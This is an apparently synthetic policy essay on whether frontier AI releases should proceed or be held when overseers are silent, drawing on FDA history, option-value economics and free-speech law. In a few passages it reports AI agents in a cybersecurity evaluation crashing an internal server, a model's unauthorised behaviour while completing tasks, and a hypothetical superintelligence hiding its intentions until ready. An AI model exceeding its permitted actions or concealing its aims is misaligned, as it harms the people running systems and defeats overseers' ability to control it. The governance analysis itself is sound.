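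On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity under the company's safety framework. OpenAI had paused some of the model's training and testing. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and set out stronger safeguards for release.

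Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI still hadn't updated the framework and was improvising safeguards that it should have written down beforehand. OpenAI could reply that it had now specified the safeguards, which is all the rule requires. The framework doesn't require the specification to appear in any particular place, or anyone other than the company's leadership to approve it. The hold was probably useful, since OpenAI did pause some work, but OpenAI could decide for itself when the hold ended.

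Four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was delaying another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

This is good evidence that OpenAI will withhold a model it had planned to sell, but weak evidence about what happens when a signatory is silent, because someone reviewed this model and decided against releasing it. Jain's remark also doesn't establish whether the advisory group, the chief executive or the board's committee made the decision. If the chief executive did, the decision doesn't show whether the committee could have stopped a chief executive who wanted to release the model.

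On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier checkpoint. The company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing" any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Under such a rule, a missing document would stop the training even if no reviewer had noticed it was missing. OpenAI was still working on the framework and described full safety cases as an aspiration.

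A rule like that needs people to write the documents. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### When nobody asks the overseers

A default for silence applies only if the decision reaches the overseers. In 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI. If the report is right, Microsoft bypassed the board, which hadn't missed a deadline or failed to reach a quorum. The requirement for joint approval didn't stop the test because Microsoft had the model and could run it without the board's answer. A stricter default wouldn't have stopped it either, but a technical lock might have, if it had kept Microsoft's engineers from running the model until the board recorded its approval.

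The Hugging Face intrusion raises a similar problem for models that are still inside the company. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. In effect, the evaluations would continue unless somebody made the case for stopping them.

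Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier warning signs. If it didn't, it couldn't have used its power to halt during those weeks. A company that needs the committee's approval has to go to it before proceeding. If the committee only has a right to object, it depends on the company to tell it what is coming, so the company also needs to have a duty to give notice.

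### What the independent ratings found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

They found that most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that "it is not clear who has final decision or veto rights". If a framework doesn't establish who decides, readers can't tell what that person's silence would mean.

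The typical company also fell furthest behind its peers' best practices in governance. A company that adopted the best governance practices found among the twelve would score 75%, but the median company scored 20%. That gap of 55 percentage points compares with 22 to 33 points in the other three areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while parts of AI risk analysis still have to be invented. If so, companies could close much of the governance gap now by adopting one another's practices.

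Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail, and it scored 75% on that criterion. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. A named executive makes a missing sign-off easier to notice, and an auditor can check afterwards whether the company waited for it.

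Anthropic's policy also seems closer than most to requiring approval. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) describes it as combining capability thresholds, risk reports and executive approvals, with external review in some cases. If a release needs an executive's approval, it should wait when the executive is silent. The company's own management would still make the decision, as at OpenAI.

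The scores predate OpenAI's 2026 document and depend more on whether a commitment exists than on its quality. They also measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, so a low score doesn't show that a company would release a model without a sign-off. OpenAI's practice, for example, was in one respect stricter than its text, because the committee was delaying models even though the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't mention its power to halt them. But a company can drop an unwritten practice without telling anyone.

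Vague wording also makes the law harder to enforce. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator would struggle to prove a company had skipped an approval if the framework never required one.

### Outside committees and evaluators

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for an independent board committee. OpenAI's case suggests that the most important thing to check in such a committee's terms is whether a release must wait for the committee's approval or stops only if the committee objects. A committee that can only object also needs to be told about each release early enough to act.

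Outside evaluators have less power than that. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received such access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

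None of this requires an evaluator to sign off on a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish "but cannot stop anything". A release can go ahead before the evaluators have finished, and even over their objections. Their work could still matter a great deal, because it gives the people who can stop a release information that management doesn't control. At OpenAI, a committee of part-time directors might find that information more useful than another formal power.

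But the evaluators' report has to reach those people before the launch. A board that hears nothing from the evaluators can't assume they found no problems, since they may still be testing or may have agreed to delay publication. Unless the company's rules require a finished report before release, the board would have to ask them what they found.

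## Choosing the default by comparing a wrong release with a wrong hold

The writers of a release rule must choose its default before knowing which systems the overseers will fail to review. Those systems will probably include both safe and unsafe ones, so either default will sometimes be wrong. A reasonable way to choose is to estimate how often each mistake would happen and how much harm it would do.

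Let p be the chance that an unreviewed system is unsafe, and H the loss from releasing an unsafe one. Let D be the loss for each day that a safe system stays on hold, and T the length of the hold in days. If nobody reviews, releasing costs pH on average. Holding costs (1 − p)DT, because only safe systems lose anything by waiting. Hold is therefore the better default when

pH > (1 − p)DT

Suppose that one unreviewed system in fifty is unsafe (p = 0.02), each day of delaying a safe system does one unit of harm (D = 1), a hold lasts 60 days (T = 60) and a wrong release does 10,000 units of harm (H = 10,000). The expected harm is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 units from releasing and 0.98 × 1 × 60 = 58.8 units from holding, so holding is the better default. If the other values stay the same, holding is better as long as a wrong release does more than 58.8 / 0.02 = 2,940 units of harm. With H at 10,000,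 holding is better for any delay shorter than about 204 days.

There is no agreed estimate of p or H for frontier models, and the better default depends heavily on both. If a wrong release would do a million units of harm, holding is better unless p is below about 1 in 17,000, but if it would do only 1,000 units, releasing is better even if one system in twenty is unsafe.

### When the default changes how often overseers act

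The default may also affect how many systems go unreviewed. Overseers have more reason to decide in time when the default is release, because if they say nothing they may later have to explain an accident, whereas under a default hold they risk little more than complaints from the developer.

Suppose overseers fail to decide in time in 10% of cases under release by default and in 50% under hold by default. The default applies only in those cases, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 200 = 20 under release by default and 0.5 × 58.8 = 29.4 under hold by default. Release is now the better default, even though holding would still be better for any single unreviewed system.

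In this example, pH is 3.4 times (1 − p)DT, so hold by default is worse than release by default if overseers miss the deadline more than 3.4 times as often under it. Drug and chemical regulators have supplied some evidence on whether real overseers respond that strongly to the default.

The example also depends on several assumptions. The least realistic is that reviews are always correct when they happen. A deadline that makes overseers answer may also make them careless. Another assumption is that the missed cases are typical, although overseers probably run late most often on the difficult ones. The hold must also end after 60 days with a correct answer, and each day of it must cost the same, which is doubtful for a model that competitors will soon overtake. Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile the result is:

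| Change to the 90% and 50% example | Loss, release by default | Loss, hold by default | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 29.4 | Release |
| Hurried reviewers under release by default pass one unsafe system in ten | 38 | 29.4 | Hold |
| 3% of the systems missed under release by default are unsafe, instead of 2% | 30 | 29.4 | Hold, barely |
| A hold lasts 30 days | 20 | 14.7 | Hold |
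| A wrong release costs 1,000 units | 2 | 29.4 | Release |
| Overseers decide in time in 95% of cases under either default | 10 | 2.9 | Hold |

Someone choosing a default shouldn't put much weight on a small advantage in such a table. More staff or a faster second review can matter more than the choice of default. If overseers decide in time in 95% of cases, either default leads to smaller losses than the better default does in the original example.

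### The value of waiting for information

The formula assumes that someone will learn during the hold whether the system is safe. Economists have studied when such a delay is worthwhile, originally for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefit of an activity enough to justify restricting it. Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). A planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

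Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. A planner can develop a tract of land now or leave it alone and decide again later. Development is permanent. Before the second decision, the planner learns θ, the unknown fact that determines whether development pays. Write B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in the two periods, with 1 for developed land and 0 for preserved land, and E for the average over the possible values of θ. The two choices are then worth:

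- Develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]
- Wait: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

A planner who overlooks the chance to learn would value waiting at B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}. This can't exceed the true value of waiting, because choosing after learning θ is at least as good as choosing before. Economists call the difference the quasi-option value.

The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If the earlier numbers hold and a safe model would bring one unit of benefit a day for a year, publishing at once has an expected value of 0.98 × 365 − 200 = 157.7. If the developer instead waits 60 days, learns whether the model is safe and publishes only if it is, the expected value is 0.98 × 305 = 298.9. Waiting is therefore better, even though publishing at once has a positive expected value and would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

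If the developer learns nothing in those 60 days, it faces the same gamble with less time left, and publishing is worth only 98.9. The whole advantage of waiting came from the information. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) applies the general rule to business investment, stating that a firm should go ahead only when it would lose more from delay than it expects to gain from new information.

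The case for hold by default is weaker when the overseers are absent. Holding a model for 60 days while nobody reviews it loses 58.8 units of benefit on average, and nobody learns anything more about the model. A hold is worthwhile only if someone keeps testing the model or a substitute reviewer takes over.

Irreversibility alone doesn't settle the matter either. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be worth taking once its lower benefits have been weighed against its costs. If a wrong release cost 2,000 units instead of 10,000, publishing at once would be worth 317.7 units, which is more than waiting for the answer would be worth.

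Fisher and Hanemann also discuss a case that reverses the argument, in which a planner can learn only by going ahead. An oil company off the California coast may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil worth extracting, and that strengthens the case for some development. They think environmental costs are usually different, since biologists can study a forest without anyone felling it. AI seems to involve both kinds of learning. A developer can test whether a model helps with weapons before anyone outside uses it, but some faults will probably appear only when thousands of people try things the testers didn't think of.

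How much release this justifies depends on how soon wider release stops teaching the developer much. If a small hosted preview reveals most of what a full launch would, the developer can learn from the preview and keep the weights private. Hosted access also lowers H because the developer can cut it off, as Anthropic did after the Fable 5 directive, whereas nobody can recall published weights. It could therefore be reasonable to stage the release, with a limited preview going ahead by default and the weights held by default.

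American policy in 2026 does nearly the reverse. Tech Brew reported in August, citing insiders, that the unpublished federal review framework covers only closed models. One likely reason is that users can strip the safeguards from open weights, so reviewing those safeguards would achieve little. But officials could still test what the model can do without safeguards. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the exclusion is a mistake.

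A hold can do permanent damage too. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as those of a project. If attackers breach a hospital while its defenders wait for a held model, the hospital can't recover the stolen records.

### Arguments for hold by default

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centrist American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory government-backed vetting of frontier models because of the risk of catastrophic harm, such as bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. A model that failed could not be released to the public. He compares this with the vetting of medicines and nuclear technology, and argues that a developer can leave a voluntary system whenever it likes.

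The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, rejects the comparison with drugs. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro writes that a drug is a physical intervention in the body, while a model is an information product, closer to software or publishing. American law generally punishes harmful publications afterwards instead of requiring permission first. That works well enough for defamation or fraud, where a victim can sue and the culprit can often pay, but it works poorly for a mass-casualty attack because no developer could compensate for the harm.

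*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a narrower reply, recommending action in advance only where responding after the first warning would be too late. That includes a takeover by superintelligent AI, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not criminal hacking with open-weight models, because smaller attacks would come first and governments could respond to them.

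The distinction is useful because an early warning can keep the eventual loss well below H. A warning helps less when the weights are already public. In 2024 the NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models and change its approach if the evidence crossed set thresholds. The government could then restrict the next model, but it couldn't recall the one that had prompted the change.

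Another argument for hold is that it gives the developer, which knows more about the system than the overseers do, a strong reason to share that knowledge, because it needs their approval. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a licensing scheme of this kind, under which companies would have to demonstrate safety through testing and threat modelling before releasing a model. Under release by default, a developer may do better by sharing as little as the rule permits.

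But a hold can also widen the gap in knowledge. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in remarks reproduced by Encode, an AI policy group, that many of the most worrying risks come from models that companies use internally. She argued that extra barriers to release would do nothing about those risks and would lengthen the time independent experts go without access. This is a serious objection to a rule that starts only at public launch, but a weaker one if the rule also covers internal use and gives outside evaluators access during the hold.

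Holding by default also removes the developer's incentive to use up the review period. If a release goes ahead whenever overseers don't act in time, a developer gains from filing late on a Friday or burying the important test in a thousand pages. Extending the review period until the developer has answered the overseer's questions, as US merger law does with merging companies, reduces that incentive but gives an overseer another way to stall.

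### Arguments for release by default

Castro's practical objection is delay. He writes that developers release new models every few months, while American safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Sexton concedes that government agencies can take years. With the earlier numbers, a five-year hold on an unreviewed system would be worthwhile only if a wrong release caused a loss of more than about 89,000 units.

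In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes a mandatory 30-day review that would run largely alongside the developer's own testing. Nobody in this debate is proposing a five-year review. Rasser argues that companies can plan and budget for a scheduled review, unlike a sudden shutdown. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted 18 days, and one customer, Legion LegalTech, told a court that losing access was making its business less viable.

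Rasser's schedule depends on enough reviewers. He puts the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, at roughly 30. Sexton wants CAISI's budget raised from $15 million to at least $100 million a year, and Castro, who opposes mandatory approval, also wants it to have more money. Both are right, because a better-staffed reviewer leaves fewer decisions to the default.

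Delay also affects people who would use the model for defence, as Hugging Face's response team did after the July intrusion. Sexton proposes giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access before the public. That lowers D, the loss from each day of a hold, but only for defenders on the list. Whoever controls the list can also use it to do favours. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not its Democratic counterpart. Without published rules, outsiders would struggle to detect such favouritism.

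Castro also argues that a hold would burden American companies while foreign developers carried on. He has a point about open weights in particular, because American reviewers cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing them. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, notes that even sceptical observers rated Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, about level with the best public models of early 2026.

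Such rivals affect the formula less clearly than Castro suggests. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, releasing another adds little harm, so H falls. But defenders and ordinary users can download it too, so they lose less if the new model is held, and D also falls. The developer may lose more sales, and a national government may care about that. An overseer who counts only harm and benefit to the public might find that a close substitute reduces both H and D without changing which default is better. The argument also fails for a model well ahead of anything its rivals have released, and a wrong release would matter most in that case.

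The most persuasive argument for release by default, at least where the government is the overseer, is that officials could otherwise block a system by staying silent. Castro warns that once a release needs permission, technical decisions become political ones. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects a licensing agency to help established companies and punish those out of political favour. If officials never review a developer's application, the developer may also have no refusal to appeal against.

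Cato nevertheless considers the present informal system worse than formal licensing, because officials apply no public standard and companies have no clear way to challenge them. It wants Congress to pass a statute with clear limits and oversight. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reaches a similar conclusion. It accepts that the executive branch may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule any restriction.

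Third Way also wants any decision to block a model to be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible. These organisations therefore agree on more than their opposing labels suggest, but they would differ over a review that was unfinished at its deadline. Third Way wants a safety judgement before launch, which implies that the model would be held. The Center for American Progress describes a power that would restrict a model only once officials used it. Rasser puts the burden of proof on the government and would let its orders lapse when it misses a deadline. That would stop the government from blocking a model by failing to act, but an agency with 30 staff might then let out models it had never examined.

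### Free-speech objections to approval rules

In the United States, a government hold may also face a First Amendment challenge. A law that requires official permission before release could count as a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it occurs. The amendment restrains governments, so it doesn't prevent a company's own board from holding a model.

Lawyers disagree about whether a model or its output is speech. Barthold (2026), writing for the technology-policy group TechFreedom, argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that the output is protected. He relies on the public's right to receive information and on developers' right to make editorial choices, such as which data to train on. Paradis, writing in Lawfare in July 2024, thought language models had a clear claim to be "pure speech". If they are, courts would apply strict scrutiny, which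 requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024) takes the opposite view. No human writes a model's weights or can read them, so the weights rarely express anyone's ideas. A chatbot's answers may include facts its makers don't know and opinions they reject. On this view, a safety law restricts the weights because of what they do, and courts should apply intermediate scrutiny, which is an easier test for the law to pass. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) likewise treats weights mainly as instructions for a machine.

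Much of the dispute goes back to *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who needed a licence to publish his encryption program. The courts treated source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to one another, as speech. Mark and Scher liken weights to object code, the machine-readable version that the appeals court declined to protect. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms and text that people produce with a model, but not the weights. If so, the government would have a stronger legal case for holding weights than for restricting a hosted chatbot, and waiting is also most valuable for weights. Thorlin (2026) is less optimistic in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finding that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

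If the First Amendment does apply, a hold that can last indefinitely is especially vulnerable. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a licensing scheme for sexually oriented businesses that set no effective time limit for the city's decision. Justice O'Connor's opinion followed an earlier film censorship case in treating the lack of a limit as "a species of unbridled discretion". Only two other justices joined that part of her opinion, but six agreed that the scheme lacked adequate safeguards, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *FW/PBS, Inc. v. City of Dallas*.

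Mark and Scher list four safeguards that a licensing scheme for protected speech should have: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to court and a burden on the government to justify refusal. A scheme that regulates only the time, place and manner of speech, regardless of content, may not need them. A court might not put AI testing in that category, because checking whether a model will explain how to build a bioweapon involves reading what it writes. Mark and Scher think a well-drafted rule could survive even strict scrutiny, since the Supreme Court has upheld limits on support for terrorist groups without requiring proof of an imminent attack.

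According to the 2024 Lawfare article, a blanket policy of rejecting developers' safety certificates without reading them could fail even the easier test. An agency that holds every model by never opening the files would come close to such a policy, whatever its statute said. One missed deadline is far from a blanket policy, but a pattern of them would help a developer's case. Silence also makes retaliation harder to rule out, because the agency has given no reason for the hold. That worry has some basis, since the EFF, a digital-rights group, has argued in court that the Pentagon's separate action against Anthropic was unlawful punishment of an uncooperative company.

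Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, advises lawmakers to build these protections into any licensing scheme for weights without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. A statute could do this without making release the default. It could treat silence after 30 days as a refusal that the developer can immediately challenge in court, where the agency would have to give its reasons. The model would remain unreleased while the court considered the case, so the statute would need to set a short deadline for the court as well.

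## What happened when drug and chemical regulators changed their default

The US Congress has twice moved a regulator from release by default to hold by default, in 1962 for new medicines and in 2016 for new industrial chemicals. Economists and government auditors have studied the results, and doctors have tracked which medicines had problems after approval. The previous section had to assume how overseers behave under each default, but this research provides some evidence.

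### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

In 1937 a liquid medicine killed about 100 Americans because its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'* explains that the act required manufacturers to present evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to object to an application and could extend that to 180. If it did nothing, the application took effect and the company could start selling the drug. According to the FDA's own history, companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962.

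In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that European doctors already prescribed widely, including for morning sickness. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, its newest reviewer. It was the second application she had been assigned, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), and her supervisors had picked it because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

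According to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, a chemist working with Kelsey noticed mistakes in the translations of the German documents, and a pharmacologist thought the animal tests were a poor guide to the danger for humans because animals absorb thalidomide badly. Kelsey, who covered the medical side, concluded that the clinical studies were incomplete and didn't support the company's claims.

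She told Merrell that its application was incomplete, without approving or rejecting it. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, this reset the clock to another 60 days. When Merrell sent more material, she found that incomplete too. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal that linked the drug to nerve damage, and she asked Merrell to show that it was safe in pregnancy. The German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide that November, after doctors had linked it to birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Thousands of children outside the United States were born with severe deformities.

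The outcome was right, but the rule had favoured Merrell. The company only had to wait, while Kelsey had to object in time in every round. If she had missed a deadline through illness and nobody had covered for her, Merrell could have started selling the drug. But she could restart the clock any number of times, so a determined reviewer could hold up a drug for years, and in practice the default depended on who reviewed the application.

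The 1938 act also let companies distribute unapproved drugs for testing, and it contained very little about how to supervise the tests. Merrell sent thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug, and some American children were born with deformities as a result. Kelsey's findings couldn't prevent this because the company didn't need an approved application to hand out the pills.

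### What the 1962 law cost

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which President Kennedy signed in October 1962, ended automatic approval. The FDA now had 180 days to evaluate an application, but the company couldn't sell the drug until the agency approved it, even if the agency missed that deadline. The same law required companies to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and to get consent from the people they tested it on.

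The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the cost in 1973. From 1951 to 1962, companies in the United States introduced about 42 new chemical entities a year, meaning drugs based on a chemical nobody had marketed before. From 1963 to 1970 the figure was about 16. Peltzman used the earlier period to estimate how many new drugs a market of a given size would normally attract, and he blamed the later shortfall on the law. He also concluded that the share of ineffective drugs among the new ones hadn't fallen. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, reports that he found the law doubled the cost of developing a drug, and that keeping drugs off the market caused a net loss of $300 million to $400 million a year in avoidable sickness and death.

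Critics doubted that the law explained the whole decline. Introductions of new drugs had begun to fall around 1960, before Congress acted, and researchers may have been running out of easy discoveries. Thalidomide had probably also made companies and doctors more cautious, regardless of the law. Research also became less productive in Britain, where the drug industry drew on the same science but was not under the same law. The decline was steeper in the United States, which suggests that regulation caused some of the loss, but less than Peltzman claimed.

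Peltzman's measure of benefit is also open to question. He inferred a drug's value largely from what the market would pay for it, but the case for the 1962 law was that doctors and patients often couldn't tell whether a drug worked. Counting new drugs also gives a minor variant the same weight as a cure. The benefit of avoiding another thalidomide is hard to estimate from eight years of data, since a disaster of that size might come once in a generation. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive concedes that there was "no obvious way to decide who is right" about whether American drug policy was too strict or too lax, but criticizes policymakers for giving studies like Peltzman's a very cold reception.

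The bigger difficulty for someone choosing a default is that Congress changed several things at once. Trials that prove a drug works take years, while waiting for a signature takes months. Automatic approval had also probably lost much of its force before 1962. The Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act* notes that the FDA could extend the 180-day limit by asking for further information, and by the end of the 1950s reviews took seven months on average. The FDA was therefore already holding many drugs past the date when its silence should have approved them. If the law caused the cost that Peltzman measured, most of it probably came from the new standard of proof rather than the change of default.

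Later experience supports Peltzman on one point, that a hold on a valuable product can lose very large benefits. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent paper on the same question, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The FDA still had to authorise those vaccines before anyone could distribute them, so the gain came from faster review while the hold stayed in place.

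### Drug trials can still start on silence

Release by default still applies at an earlier stage, when a company wants to test a new drug on people. An American company sends the FDA an application and may begin the trial 30 days after the agency receives it, unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends the trial. After a hold, the FDA is supposed to answer within 30 days of receiving a full response to its concerns, but if it doesn't, the company still has to wait for permission to proceed.

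Other large jurisdictions also let some trials start without an express answer, though their rules differ more than the phrase "tacit authorisation" suggests.

| Jurisdiction | Time to decide | If the regulator is silent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| European Union | 10 days to check the file, 45 to assess it and 5 to announce a decision, with up to 31 more for questions | A country that doesn't announce a decision is bound by the lead country's scientific conclusion |
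| China | 60 working days, or 30 for certain innovative drugs | The trial may begin |
| India | 30 working days for drugs discovered or developed in India; 90 for most others | Deemed approval for the Indian drugs only; the others wait |

Under the European rule, when a company wants to run a trial in several countries, one of them leads the scientific assessment, and its conclusion becomes the decision of any other country that doesn't respond. Silence alone is therefore not consent, because at least one regulator must have read the file. If the lead country never finishes its assessment, the others have no conclusion to adopt. India's faster route applies only to drugs that the company also intends to make and sell there, so it is partly an industrial policy. A company that relies on the silence of India's drug regulator must also notify it before starting.

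None of the four lets a company sell a new drug because a regulator missed a deadline. The difference is justified because a trial exposes a limited number of people, who have agreed to the risk and whom doctors watch closely. If something goes wrong, the company can stop dosing the same day. In a London trial in 2006, all six men who received an antibody called TGN1412 suffered organ failure within hours. The British regulator had expressly approved that trial, so it hadn't started by default, but the harm was limited to six people because the trial was so small. If pharmacies had been selling the antibody, far more patients might have taken it before anyone saw the pattern.

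In the earlier loss formula, H is much lower for a trial than for a sale. A trial also produces the evidence the regulator will need later, so delaying it delays that evidence as well as the benefit. Article 60 of the EU AI Act likewise treats an authority's silence as approval only for tests.

An American clinical trial also needs the approval of an institutional review board, a committee that examines the ethics of research on people. A company can therefore start a trial without hearing from the FDA, but not without the board's approval. A rule for AI previews could likewise let a preview go ahead when one overseer is silent, provided that another has approved it.

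### Target dates without deemed approval

By the 1980s, patients with AIDS and drug companies were both complaining that the FDA took too long. Rather than bring back automatic approval, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency committed to completing 90% of reviews on time, within six months for "priority" drugs and twelve months for standard ones. The target for standard drugs was shortened to ten months after 1997. If the FDA misses a target date, the drug stays off the market.

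Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that if the FDA missed its goals, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff. The law therefore shows what a deadline does when a drug stays on hold until the agency approves it. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so the deadlines can't explain all of the faster approvals after 1992.

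The timing of approvals changed sharply. Carpenter and his co-authors studied 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated how likely the agency was to approve a pending drug in each month of its review. For priority drugs under the six-month target, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had fallen to about a twelfth of the sixth-month rate. Before 1992, the approval rate in the sixth month was unusually low.

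When the target for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak moved with it. This is strong evidence that the target dates caused the bunching, since nothing about the drugs would make them ready two months earlier.

### Whether approvals near the deadline are less safe

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before the deadline had more safety problems afterwards. Of the drugs approved in the last two months before a target date, 14% were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind a label can carry. The rate for drugs approved at other times was 3%.

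The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter accepted some of the corrections and published a revised analysis with a 151-page memo. In the memo, he admitted that he had "omitted four or five of the black box warnings" but said that the FDA's own records had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a serious problem, compared with 5% of 226 others.

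The gap remained after the corrections, but it depends on so few drugs that the argument over individual warnings mattered. Fifteen per cent of 88 is about 13, and 5% of 226 is about 11, so reclassifying four or five drugs changes the result noticeably.

The 2012 paper used a slightly larger sample of 337 drugs and controlled for the disease each drug treated, how novel it was and how much experience its maker had. The odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Companies also discontinued particular doses or forms of these drugs somewhat more often, but that difference could have been chance. Carpenter and his co-authors suggest, based on records of the FDA's advisory committees, that the damage happens late in the review. A reviewer who is short of time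 may settle the main question properly and then rush the label, which tells doctors about doses and dangers.

FDA staff came to a different conclusion. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, looked at more than 200 drugs submitted after November 1997. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, 11 of these drugs were later withdrawn and 30 received new boxed warnings, but how close the approval came to the target date predicted neither outcome. Schick and colleagues think reviewers may be unable to foresee such problems from the data they receive. If so, giving them more time wouldn't help much. But with so few withdrawals and warnings, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

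A separate team outside the FDA did find a link between approval near the deadline and later safety events. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted 123 safety events, including the FDA's public safety communications. Products approved near the deadline had 1.9 times as many events as others, with a plausible range from 1.19 to 3.05. Products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest.

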